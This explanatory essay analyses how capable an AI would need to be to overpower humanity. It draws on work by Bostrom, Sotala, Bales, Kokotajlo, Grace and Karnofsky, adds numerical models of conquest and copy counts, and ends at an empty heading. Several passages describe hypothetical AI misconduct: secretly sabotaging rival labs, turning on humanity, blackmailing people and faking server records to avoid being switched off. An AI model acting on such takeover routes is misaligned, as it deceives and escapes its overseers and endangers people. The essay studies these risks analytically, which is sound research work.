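# How powerful an AI would have to be to overpower humanity

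## What does it mean for an AI to be more powerful than humanity?

In an AI takeover, AI systems seize power and leave humanity disempowered. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described an early version of this worry. He imagined a machine that could surpass anyone at every intellectual activity. Because those activities include designing machines, he expected it to build better ones and leave human intelligence far behind. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from Good's passage and works out how fast such growth could go. An AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task is usually called a superintelligence. Much of the vocabulary for debating it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

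Those arguments draw on two different pictures of the threat. In one, the AI can do anything. It can invent any weapon it needs, foresee every countermove and talk anyone into anything. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) connects this picture with the assumption that an AI able to rewrite its own programs would turn itself into a godlike intellect. The paper argues that such fears are exaggerated because extra reasoning ability brings diminishing returns in open-ended, real-world domains.

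The other picture asks much less of the machine. The AI need only be able to do more than people can do to stop it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, write this as a difference between two quantities that change over time:

gap = (consequential capabilities of AI systems) − (human capacity to control them)

They concede that neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand for a comparison. A widening gap doesn't prove much by itself, because the safeguards may have had margin to spare, and a gap that stays the same may already be unsafe. But they argue that control can fail even if the AI doesn't outdo people in every field. Fairly limited systems could become hard to control if people deployed enough of them or connected them to important decisions. An argument against an all-powerful AI therefore doesn't rule out one that is merely more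 powerful than humanity.

### Stronger than whom, and when

A capability gap is the difference between what the AI side can do and what people can do against it, in a given contest at a given time. The contest matters because a chess program that beats every grandmaster has no advantage over people in a physical fight. The gap can also change over time. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

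The researcher Kaj Sotala argues in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* that the skill an AI would need at making biological weapons before it posed a major risk depends on how well the world can defend against them. The same AI could be a mortal danger to a society with no disease surveillance but a manageable one to a society that can detect outbreaks early and produce vaccines quickly. Sotala also points out that causing enormous harm doesn't require superhuman intelligence. Someone with authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence because they have access to the weapons, so any measure of power should include access.

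Whether an AI is more powerful than humanity also depends on the technology humans have. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper about rivalry between states, argues that a very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive lead over competitors using current AI, but not over competitors whose systems are only slightly behind. People defending themselves against a hostile AI would presumably use whatever other AI they still controlled, so the relevant comparison is rarely between an AI and unaided humans.

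In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought a sufficiently sophisticated AI might do reasonably well in all-out conflict with the world of 2014 because that world was completely unprepared. He would have been surprised if the world were still unprepared once human-level AI looked plausible. If he was right to expect preparation, the power an AI needs to win rises as AI improves, but hardly at all if governments prepare slowly.

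### Power-to and power-over

So far "power" has meant the ability to prevail in a contest. In ordinary speech it also covers wealth, skill and influence, and much confusion about takeover comes from mixing up these meanings. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) draws on earlier political theory to distinguish two senses of power. Power-over, roughly as the political scientist Robert Dahl defined it, is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Power-to is the capacity to carry out a broad range of actions, whatever anyone else does.

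Power-over is not always bad for the people subject to it. A basketball coach decides who trains, how, and in which position, but if the coach does so honourably, with the team's consent and for the players' good, nobody would call the players disempowered. Disempowerment requires something more, and Bales describes three ways AI could disempower people.

- **Domination** is illegitimate power over someone. A landlord who makes a tenant run unpaid errands, under threat of eviction, dominates the tenant.
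- **Incapacitation** is the loss of the capacity to build a decent life: to get food and shelter, form friendships, do something worthwhile. A factory that drains the river upstream can do this to a farming village without giving the farmers a single order.
- **Disenfranchisement** is the loss of influence over the shape of civilisation as a whole. A small-scale likeness would be a town whose residents have good jobs and comfortable houses, but where a distant company decides on every road, school and law.

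Bales imagines a future in which humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources and has a flourishing society there, while AI systems settle the rest of the Milky Way. Nobody starves or takes orders, but humans have no say over nearly everything that happens from then on. Whether this counts as disempowerment depends partly on how bad one thinks it is, and Bales leaves the question somewhat open.

His distinction between domination and power-to shows that one short argument fails because it uses "power" in two senses. The argument is that when one party gains power another must lose it, AI systems will gain power, and so humans will lose it. The first premise is true of domination, which requires someone to dominate, but false of power-to. A researcher who cures cancer may gain power-to by growing rich, and the patients gain some too by living longer. Yet power-to is the kind that AI systems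 seem likely to pursue, since the standard argument for expecting them to seek power concerns things (money, energy, computers) that help with almost any goal.

A longer argument may still succeed. An AI could acquire power-to by taking limited resources, such as land or easily mined minerals, and so leave less for everyone else. Or it could acquire resources harmlessly and then use them to control people or make the world less habitable. How far either process went would depend a good deal on what Bales calls the scope of the AI's goals. A system that must give advice on one stock trade within the next minute has little use for the world's resources, while a system that aims to make as much money as possible, with no limit on when or how, has a use for all of them. Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the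 case for expecting these is speculative.

An AI's total achievements are a poor guide to how its power compares with humanity's. AI systems could do most of the world's science and still be unable to make anyone obey them if people kept control of the power stations and the courts. A much less accomplished system might be able to force people to obey if it controlled them instead.

### World domination and lower bars

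Bostrom calls the most demanding threshold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other assets large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. The term is now also used for rivalry between states. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes how a country might use powerful AI to gain such an advantage, for instance by developing new weapons of mass destruction or automating key industries. It also cites a comparison between the sole owner of a superintelligence and the conquistadors.

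Judging whether a real lead was decisive is harder than the definition suggests. One participant in Grace's reading group offered the American atomic monopoly of 1945 as an example of a decisive lead, arguing that the United States might have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities immediately and building more bombs while the Soviet Union recovered. Another replied that the Soviet Union had survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so it was unlikely to collapse after losing a few cities. Neither view can be tested, but the second participant was right to consider how much damage the other side could absorb.

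Sotala thinks world domination is too high a threshold for concern, because an AI could wreck civilisation and perish in the process without ever dominating the world. He therefore defines a major strategic advantage as a lead large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, where a catastrophe seriously damages human well-being on a global scale and kills at least ten million people. In one of his scenarios, many developers build AI systems that are not yet enormously capable. Each system turns on humanity despite poor odds, because it expects its odds to be even worse if a rival system acts first. People eventually contain all of them, but only after catastrophic losses.

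An AI could reach this lower bar through a single crucial capability, such as cyberattack, biological warfare or manipulating people. One such capability might be enough to cause great harm even if the AI did not surpass humans in general. According to Sotala's chapter *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, these capabilities could emerge at any stage from today's narrow systems to full superintelligence.

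The ten-million threshold measures the capacity to do harm, which isn't enough to show that an AI could overpower humanity. Humans crossed it in both world wars, with no superior intelligence on either side, and humanity as a whole stayed in charge of its affairs. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that extinction needs a separate argument. Because populations live far apart in differing circumstances, they say, anyone who predicts that all of them would die must explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would fail everywhere. Lasting domination may require something else, since the EA Forum's entry suggests that a ruler might have to be safe from present and future attacks. An AI could therefore be capable of one of these outcomes but far from capable of another.

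### What people can bring to bear

All of these thresholds refer to the human side of the contest, and it is easy to overstate what stands there. Humanity owns a great many factories, weapons and laboratories. Its collective capacity to respond is what people and institutions can bring to bear against a threat in time, which is a good deal less. A rough way to picture it is as a product:

capacity to respond = resources × knowledge of the threat × agreement to act × time

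Resources here means everything people could in principle use. The other three factors are fractions between zero and one. Knowledge is the share of those resources whose owners realise that there is a threat and roughly what it is. Agreement is the share of those informed owners who will act together, and time is the share of their effort that takes effect before the contest is decided. As an illustration, if each fraction were one half, the mobilised share, meaning the share of humanity's resources that enters the contest, would be one eighth. If any fraction is zero, the mobilised share is also zero, however large humanity's resources are.

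The product formula is a simplification, because its factors affect one another and some resources are more useful than others. An early warning gives people more time, for example, and an open attack would alert many people to the threat within hours. A few engineers at the right data centre might do more than an army division. Similar limits apply to the AI, whose copies may also lack information, time or agreement among themselves. Even so, the formula shows why comparing total assets can mislead, and it is relevant to the dispute over whether an AI must be more powerful than everyone else combined.

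### Why no AI would be omnipotent

Physics and mathematics limit what any AI can do, regardless of what people do. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), sets a very high standard for superintelligence. A superintelligent system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. Genewein and colleagues hold that even this system would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent. Signals travel no faster than light, computation uses energy, measurements have finite precision, and some problems have no general solution. More practically, building things takes time and materials. The report cautions, however, that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a particular feat, such as curing ageing, is possible.

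Experiments are also slow. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) describes research as a cycle of forming a hypothesis, testing it, and refining it based on the result. Running a thousand tests at once produces more results, but a test that depends on an earlier result still has to wait for it. When a test involves growing cells or fabricating a part, faster thinking shortens only the time between tests. How much this protects people depends on a hostile AI's plan. An AI that needed new physics would wait a long time, whereas one that could use existing weapons might need few experiments.

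Another limit, according to Ord, is that a perfect reasoner can still lose an unbalanced game. A flawless chess player who starts without a queen can lose to a merely good one, and an AI that begins a conflict with no territory or factories of its own may be at a similar disadvantage.

The most exact argument concerns prediction. *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, by Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson, starts from chaos theory, the study of systems in which small uncertainties grow exponentially. Weather is the classic example. Simulations forecast it fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess from the historical averages for the place. Because errors grow exponentially, extending a forecast requires far more precise measurements. If errors double every two days (a figure for illustration), measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely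 allows about ten more doublings, which extends the forecast by twenty days. Another twenty days would require another thousandfold improvement, and eventually thermal noise and quantum uncertainty would prevent any further gain.

Chaos therefore sets a low limit on some skills, which narrows the gap between an AI and people because neither can exceed it. Heninger and Johnson suspect that this applies to parts of human behaviour. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically. Researchers haven't settled whether the brain as a whole does, but if it does, precise and lasting manipulation of a person would be harder than many takeover stories assume.

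Readers of their post objected that intelligence consists in steering events, which does not require predicting them in full. People cope with weather more by building sturdy houses than by forecasting it. A skilled pinball player keeps the ball in the parts of the table where the next shot is manageable. An AI with hostile aims could likewise choose plans that work across many possible futures. One reader noted that con artists already manipulate people well without any theory of the brain. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly argues that an AI would probably not break hard limits in computing but might find unexpected ways around the assumptions that people build on them, much as a thief might steal a key instead of breaking the cipher.

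The objection shows that unpredictability alone would not keep people safe. But in a chaotic system a single push soon loses its intended effect, so whoever is steering must keep observing and correcting. Another commenter inferred that defenders who observe and react more quickly than an intruder can cancel its influence with much less intelligence than it has, unless it can first disable them. By the same reasoning, if a moderately superhuman AI had to keep intervening to make one person serve its purposes, a few weeks out of its reach might be enough to undo its influence.

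## Must an AI be stronger than everyone else combined?

The most demanding view in the takeover debate is that an entity that wants to take over the world "needs more power than the rest of the world combined", as the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo summarised it. His essay *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) argues against this view, and in a comment below it he named Katja Grace and Paul Christiano among the people he had heard defend it. On this view, the entity must start out as something like the United States or China, or grow much faster than everyone else for a while. An AI might grow that fast if AI systems in a single place improved one another very quickly, but people who hold the view expect such growth to be spread fairly widely.

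### What Grace and Christiano wrote

Kokotajlo was summarising conversations, but he worded the rule himself. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, comes close to it without stating it. She disputes the step from "smarter than a person" to "able to overpower humanity". People are powerful, she argues, mainly because they inherit knowledge and coordinate in large numbers. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence in modern America can order drinks from across the oceans. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. She reckons that anyone who expects an AI somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a project of that size is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

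That argument is about out-inventing a society, which is different from conquering one. Grace comes closest to giving a threshold for takeover when she considers the total amount of thinking AI systems do. She suggests that systems that were together slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could. Almost all of the dispute is about cases between those two, and she doesn't say where between them the threshold falls. She also lists money, allies and social standing as sources of power alongside intelligence, and imagines AI systems so persuasive that people might willingly hand them power. Such systems wouldn't need to be stronger than the people who empowered them, so this passage fits poorly with the strict rule.

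*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) is mostly about the way powerful AI would arrive. Christiano expected slightly weaker systems to come first and transform the world, with military capabilities almost as great as those of the stronger systems that followed. This implies that no AI is likely to get far ahead of its rivals, but it leaves open how far ahead would be enough. Christiano wrote in the essay that the main disagreement isn't about what happens once a superintelligence exists, a remark that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, quoted in an exchange with him. Christiano's 2014 comment that a sophisticated AI might do reasonably well against an unprepared world also fits poorly with a fixed rule about relative strength, which would make preparation irrelevant.

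In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo again paraphrases his opponents, this time with a better-argued version of the claim. They argue that technology rarely advances in sudden jumps, so one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect progress to look like the Industrial Revolution instead, with many projects growing at once and copying one another through trade and theft. The leader's rivals would always be only slightly weaker, and they would form coalitions to offset its lead.

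Whether an AI must be stronger than everyone else combined depends mostly on how many others unite against it. If everyone does, in time and with everything they have, the AI must outmatch their combined strength. It doesn't need to be that strong if many of them stay out of the fight or arrive too late, and it needs even less strength if some of them join its side.

### Conquest one rival at a time

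In *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a short talk from 2020, Kokotajlo argues that conquest is largely a diplomatic process of getting people to obey. A conqueror does this by winning battles and by offering a better Schelling point than rival rulers do. (A Schelling point is an outcome people settle on because each expects the others to settle on it.) The conqueror can start small and face rivals one at a time, gaining allies for the next battle with each victory, and some rivals join without fighting. His evidence is the Spanish and Portuguese conquests of the early sixteenth century, in which small forces with better but far from invincible equipment overcame much larger states. In his view, it is therefore a mistake to reason that an AI, because it would begin in a laboratory with little money and few resources, could only become stronger than the whole world through godlike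 intelligence or technology.

In the discussion after the talk, Kokotajlo said that from a list of the conquistadors' assets he would have guessed they could take on a force ten times their size, but they defeated empires about ten thousand times bigger. He wondered whether estimates made on paper needed some large multiplier. Another participant objected to using a multiplier. If each conquest helps with the next, conquest spreads like an epidemic, and once the attacker's advantage passes some threshold, the number of people available to conquer matters more than the size of the advantage. Similarly, the richest people are cleverer or harder-working than average by enough to stay on top of businesses that can grow to the size of the world, but not by a factor of a million. Kokotajlo agreed. On this account, an AI needs enough of an advantage to win its early conquests and keep expanding,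 which could be far less than it would need to beat everyone at once.

However, another commenter pointed out that nobody has ever conquered the whole world. By one participant's estimate, large premodern empires tended to stop growing at around 60 million people, and the Mongols reached about 110 million but split within a generation in a war of succession. Kokotajlo attributed this to slow communication over long distances and to conquerors losing cohesion as their enemies become weaker and more remote. AI systems would suffer less from slow communication, but it is much harder to predict whether they would stay united after winning.

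In a later review of his essay, Kokotajlo rejects what he calls "the China argument". The argument is that China is far more capable than any human being and still can't take over the world, so an AI would have to be enormously more capable than the most powerful human being to do it. He says this is a flawed model of how conquest works and that history contains plenty of counterexamples.

The China argument shows that a huge lead over any single person isn't sufficient. To show that an AI must be stronger than everyone else combined, it also has to assume that China would take over the world if it had more power. But other governments have watched China for decades, arm themselves with it in mind and belong to alliances, and several have nuclear weapons. The Chinese government also may not want to rule the world. A contender that nobody had noticed, or that each side hoped to use against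 the other, would meet much less opposition. The conquistadors' victories show only that superior strength isn't always necessary. We can't tell from a few spectacular successes how often small forces succeed, and none of the defeated empires had radio or nuclear weapons.

Kokotajlo considers the disagreement fairly important for estimating risk. He cites a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who put the chance of AI systems with bad goals taking over at only 40 per cent, even after they had escaped, sought power and caused a trillion dollars of damage. If conquest works as Kokotajlo thinks, that figure looks low. He argues that such systems might need no new physical technology, only better software for drones, missile defence, cyberattack, military intelligence and propaganda. The war might even be between two groups of people, one of which had AI advisers that somehow ended up ruling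 it.

### Two illustrations in numbers

A simple model shows how much depends on who joins which side. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Suppose the AI side holds a share *a* of the world's resources, recruits a further share *r* through local allies, and is *q* times as effective with each unit as its opponents are. The opponents bring a mobilised share *f* into the contest. The AI side prevails if

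q(a + r) > f

If the AI side holds one per cent of the world's resources and recruits another ten per cent, then *a* = 0.01 and *r* = 0.10. If its opponents mobilise a fifth of the world's resources (*f* = 0.20), *q* must exceed 0.20/0.11, or about 1.8, so being twice as effective as they are is enough. If they mobilise three fifths (*f* = 0.60), *q* must exceed about 5.5. The table below shows the effectiveness the AI side needs, with *a* still at 0.01.

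| Share recruited (r) | Needed if f = 0.20 | Needed if f = 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 60 |
| 0.10 | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 1.9 |

The rule that Kokotajlo attacks corresponds to an extreme case in which the AI recruits nobody and everyone else mobilises everything, so *f* is 0.99 and *q* must exceed 99. If the AI recruits a tenth of the world's resources, the *q* it needs falls by a factor of eleven at any given level of mobilisation. Recruits who would otherwise have fought for the defenders matter even more, because they add to one side and subtract from the other. If *r* is 0.10 and *f* is 0.20, and another 0.05 changes sides, both shares become 0.15 and the AI side can win even if it is slightly less effective per unit than its opponents.

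Effectiveness per unit differs from intelligence. Grace cites figures suggesting that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. A brilliant AI whose recruits had to use ordinary trucks and factories might have a *q* not far above one.

This model treats the opponents as a single block. Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published around the start of the First World War, shows what can happen when they fight separately. It describes two forces, of sizes A and B, that shoot at each other. Every unit can fire at any enemy unit, so each side loses units at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still firing. With units of equal quality and a constant *k* for how fast they hit one another, this gives

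dA/dt = −kB and dB/dt = −kA

Multiplying the left-hand equation by A and the right-hand one by B gives −kAB in both cases. A² and B² therefore fall at the same rate, so the difference between them stays constant.

A force of 10 would lose to 20 units acting together, because the square of its size, 100, is less than the square of theirs, 400. About 17 of the 20 would survive. If the same force fought the 20 in five groups of 4, one group at a time, each battle would take 16 off the square of its size, which would fall from 100 to 20. The force would beat all five groups and end with about 4.5 units, the square root of 20. To beat all 20 at once, its units would have to be more than four times as good as theirs. If one unit of bystanders joined the force after each of the five battles, as in Kokotajlo's account of conquest, it would finish with about 11 units, more than it started with.

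These results, again only illustrations, depend on the attacker being able to concentrate its fire. In hand-to-hand fighting, where each unit faces one opponent at a time and equals trade losses one for one, dividing the enemy doesn't help in this way. The force of 10 would be down to 2 after beating two groups, and would lose to the third. The square law would better describe an AI that could turn all its effort on one company or government at a time than one whose machines were tied to particular places.

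Both models leave out things that decide real conflicts. A surprise attack may succeed before the defenders mobilise. An attacker who captures a large force's leaders can defeat it without fighting, if their subordinates won't act without orders. Defenders also learn, so the last three groups in the example might join forces after seeing two defeats. They would then be 12 against about 8 and would win. Larger armies also offer little protection against some weapons. Having twice as many soldiers does little to stop a virus or protect a power grid from a cyberattack.

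### When a single capability is enough

Weapons of that kind are central to Sotala's argument from crucial capabilities. He observes that people fear superintelligence because they assume it would have whatever abilities a takeover requires. An AI with those abilities would be just as dangerous even if it was mediocre at everything else. He therefore rejects the common reply that intelligence has many dimensions and no AI will excel in all of them, since an AI would only have to excel in the ones a takeover requires. He expects other crucial capabilities besides cyberattack, biological warfare and social manipulation, and he thinks many combinations of lesser abilities could be equally dangerous.

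How good an AI must be at any of these depends on the defences it meets. Suppose each person who catches a disease would infect three others if nobody intervened. If one society prevents half of those infections through masks, isolation and vaccines, each case leads to 1.5 more and the outbreak grows. If another society prevents three quarters, each case leads to 0.75 more and the outbreak dies out. To make an outbreak grow there, an attacker would need a disease in which each case would infect more than four others if nobody intervened. The societies' total wealth and military strength matter little, except insofar as they help provide such defences.

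Sotala also doubts that a dangerous AI would have to start with nothing. Its makers might release it to make a profit, to keep up with competitors, or because they trusted it, and they might put it in charge of a large corporation. Or it might officially only advise the company but run it in practice, because its advice had never been wrong and managers would fear losing their jobs if they ignored it. In one of his scenarios, Google relies on an AI strategist whose hard-to-understand code secretly sabotages other developers' AI projects until Google is the dominant world power. In the mobilisation model, such an AI would have a large *a* from the start and face an *f* close to zero, since hardly anyone would think a contest was under way.

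The argument is most convincing about harm. Sotala himself says that most of the crucial capabilities on his list are ones that could inflict major damage, but an AI that could start a pandemic might have no way to make the survivors obey it. Social manipulation is the exception, because it can bring people over to the attacker's side.

### Different outcomes have different thresholds

Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong AI empowerment. He and Sotala are mostly discussing different outcomes, so this conflicts with Sotala less than it may appear to. Bales has in mind incapacitation or disenfranchisement on a global scale. He says AI systems would be in a position to bring this about if they were much more capable than people at a range of relevant tasks, outnumbered them, and were voluntarily given a great deal of power, though he doesn't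 claim that every one of these conditions is necessary.

His scenario in which AI systems settle the galaxy while people keep the Earth also shows that having more resources than everyone else combined might not be enough. If people had very destructive weapons that would survive a first strike, even purely self-interested AI systems might decide that the Earth's resources weren't worth the risk of retaliation.

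An AI has to get past the relevant defences only once to cause a catastrophe in Sotala's sense. Domination is different because the AI has to find people, give them orders and deal with those who refuse, which takes a great many machines or local allies.

To keep control, an AI would have to go on doing this while its opponents look for a way out. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* offers a test for lasting control. An actor has a decisive strategic advantage if it can, on its own, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than it has while its own development continues, and if it could plausibly bring itself to do so. A state that won a war but couldn't prevent a defeated rival from secretly building a better AI ten years later would fail the test. So would a state with a devastating weapon that it would never use. Pimpale's example is a pathogen that kills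 99 per cent of humanity and spares a chosen few, which might count as a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy.

To cause extinction, an attacker has to reach everyone, including people on remote islands, but it doesn't need anyone to obey it. An AI would not have to reach these thresholds in a fixed order. An actor that could kill most of humanity with a pathogen might be unable to govern a single city. An AI that ruled through banks and police forces might have no way to kill people who used neither, and one that still relied on people to run its power stations would lose its electricity if it killed them all.

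However, a catastrophe could make it easier for an AI to dominate humanity later. Sotala borrows the term "global turbulence" for a situation in which institutions are under strain, and coordination and long-term planning become harder. If people contained one hostile AI but hundreds of millions died, the survivors might be able to mobilise much less against the next.

### The dispute over decisive strategic advantage

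Most of the recent analyses are about whether a country could use AI to dominate other countries. Unlike an AI, a country starts with territory, an army and a legal government, but much of the reasoning also applies to whether an AI could overpower humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence will give "a decisive military advantage", perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* calls this kind of view a "dominance doctrine". According to this doctrine, AI systems that automate AI research turn a small lead into one that rivals can't close, and the leader can then neutralise rivals' defences cheaply and at little risk. According to what the paper calls the "replacement doctrine", AI will take over many human jobs but won't let any one actor prevail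 over all the others.

*Counter considerations on AI arms races* (2025) distinguishes two claims that are often made together. The first is that some achievable AI technology, however hard to build, would bring a decisive strategic advantage. The second is that the United States can obtain it. A reader can accept the first claim and still doubt that anyone will have the technology long enough to use it before others catch up.

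Pimpale gives several reasons for that doubt. If AI continues to develop along the lines of today's large language models, the step from human-level to strongly superhuman systems should take months or years, not the hours or weeks that some earlier writers feared, so several projects would probably be improving at the same time. New weapons also have to work alongside existing forces, and their secrets may leak. Kokotajlo has revised his own argument that a single project could gain a decisive lead while AI progress stayed gradual. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he reports that this argument, a key one in his earlier post, had an important flaw, and he offers an improved version. He still endorses the conquistador essay, which claims that a conqueror can succeed without outmatching everyone else combined.

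Retaliation is a harder problem for an attacker than diffusion of technology, because a much weaker victim may still be able to inflict unacceptable damage. Nuclear deterrence rests on this fact. Pimpale argues that an aggressor must therefore make the victim's leaders unable or unwilling to strike back, destroy the weapons they would use, or ensure that retaliation wouldn't hurt it. Rulers who don't care about their own population are already hard to deter by threatening cities. A hostile AI might be just as indifferent to cities, but threats to the data centres it ran on might still deter it.

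Rivals may also act before anyone has a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security that Pimpale cites, argues that countries which expect a competitor to gain one have a strong incentive to sabotage its AI projects by hacking or physical attack. This is the coalition argument with the opponents mobilising earlier, and it is plausible for a large national project that every intelligence service is watching. It is much weaker against what Pimpale calls covert capabilities, which work only while others don't know about them, such as a swarm of armed drones that an AI laboratory has built in secret. An AI that began with very little would presumably have to rely on such capabilities, and the combined strength of everyone else would protect them only if they discovered the plan in time.

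## Could human-level AIs win by numbers alone?

An AI that began with very little might soon grow, because anyone with enough computer chips can run more copies of it. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, uses this fact to argue that AI systems with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity. They could do it by coming to outnumber people and control more resources than people do. He also takes seriously the idea that a vastly superhuman AI could win by inventing weapons or manipulating people. His argument from numbers assumes that the copies would work together, which needs an argument of its own.

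### Karnofsky's arithmetic

Developing an AI system costs far more than using it. Developers train the system in one enormous computation, and when that ends, they can use the same hardware to run it.

Karnofsky's footnotes put numbers on this. The unit is the FLOP, a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication. He supposes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, that training it takes 10³⁰ FLOP, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. He adapted these figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates AI's computing needs by comparison with the brain and other biological processes. The hardware could then supply

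10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is a little over 300 million years, or 300 million copies running for a year each. The copies would equal 6 per cent of the world's working-age population, which Karnofsky puts at about 5 billion. That is within the 5 to 10 per cent range he gives. They would also outnumber America's armed forces, including reserves, by more than a hundred to one.

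The result depends heavily on the compute needed to run each copy, which Karnofsky set at about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. Raising it tenfold would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. He notes, though, that using central estimates for every input would produce a larger population at a later date.

One reader objected that a company might spend its whole budget on training and have nothing left for running copies. Karnofsky replied that investors who had paid for a speculative project would probably pay as much again once it worked.

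Karnofsky treats 300 million copies as a starting point. The copies could grow to billions by earning money to rent more hardware and by researching ways to run more copies on the same chips. He expects that by then companies and governments would be using AI throughout the economy, perhaps to operate robots and military drones. Unlike a foreign army, these AIs would already be inside the institutions that people would need for their defence.

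He also answers the suggestion that people could just switch the servers off. The copies would need an "AI headquarters", his term for property where they could run safely. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting it for them, or fake the records on a company's servers so that they seemed to be doing their assigned work. The plan starts with deception and local allies, so numbers alone wouldn't be enough.

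### The same sum with newer figures

In Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) made a similar estimate for a real company. They compared how much text OpenAI's model GPT-5 produces with how much a person thinks. GPT-5 produced around 19 trillion tokens a day, each about three quarters of a word. A person thinking at 380 words a minute gets through about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 80 million workers.

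That count would be right if GPT-5 needed as many tokens as a person to do a job, but it often needs more. On software tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, it used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. This lowers the count to between 2.4 and 24 million. Denain and colleagues combined the two methods and reached a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. They stress that these workers can do only the tasks that GPT-5 can do.

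We can use the same figures to check Karnofsky's assumption about how much computation it takes to run the AIs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing power, estimates that GPT-5 uses 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. An hour of human work therefore takes between 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or between 3 × 10¹² and 1.7 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. Karnofsky's guess of 10¹⁴ is near the upper end of this range, so his assumption has held up well for work that AI can do at all.

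The supply of AI chips has grown since Denain and colleagues wrote. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) measures each developer's computing power in H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. At the end of 2025, OpenAI could use the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, and five leading developers together could use about 6.1 million. The table shows how many copies or workers these chips could support if they did nothing else.

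| Hardware at the end of 2025 | Copies at Karnofsky's running cost | Digital workers at Denain and colleagues' ratio |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 million | 25 million |
| Five developers together | 15 million | 90 million |

A copy in the middle column runs day and night, while a digital worker works eight hours a day. After adjusting for that, the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of about two. Both estimates are very uncertain, since the upper end of the original interval is 750 times the lower end. Even 90 million digital workers would equal less than 2 per cent of the working-age population, and running them would take every chip that the five developers use for customers, training and experiments.

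OpenAI would need about 75 times its 2025 hardware to run 300 million copies, using Karnofsky's figure for the computing power per copy. Its computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. At that pace it would reach the required level in a little over three years, or in about four if its hardware only tripled each year. The chips for his scenario could therefore exist around 2030, well before his date of 2036, but only if growth remains extraordinarily fast until then.

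Some forecasts are higher. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to use 6 per cent of its computing power to run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI, each thinking at 50 times human speed. *Counting AGIs* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner's guess of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once AI matches people.

Companies have deployed the equivalent of millions of AI workers whose abilities are very uneven. Karnofsky had pictured a single system that could do anything a person can do remotely, followed by a sudden population of copies. This was his simplest assumption, and it has held up worst. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had a success rate of 79 per cent at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent at writing the code that serves models to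 users. People have had years to get used to large numbers of AI workers before any of them could replace a person completely. This gives people time to prepare, but it also gives AI systems time to spread into important jobs.

The feedback loop in his argument, in which AI helps to improve AI, has begun to appear. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an eleven-week METR investigation of Anthropic. METR found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers still controlled the work.

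### What copies add, and what they don't

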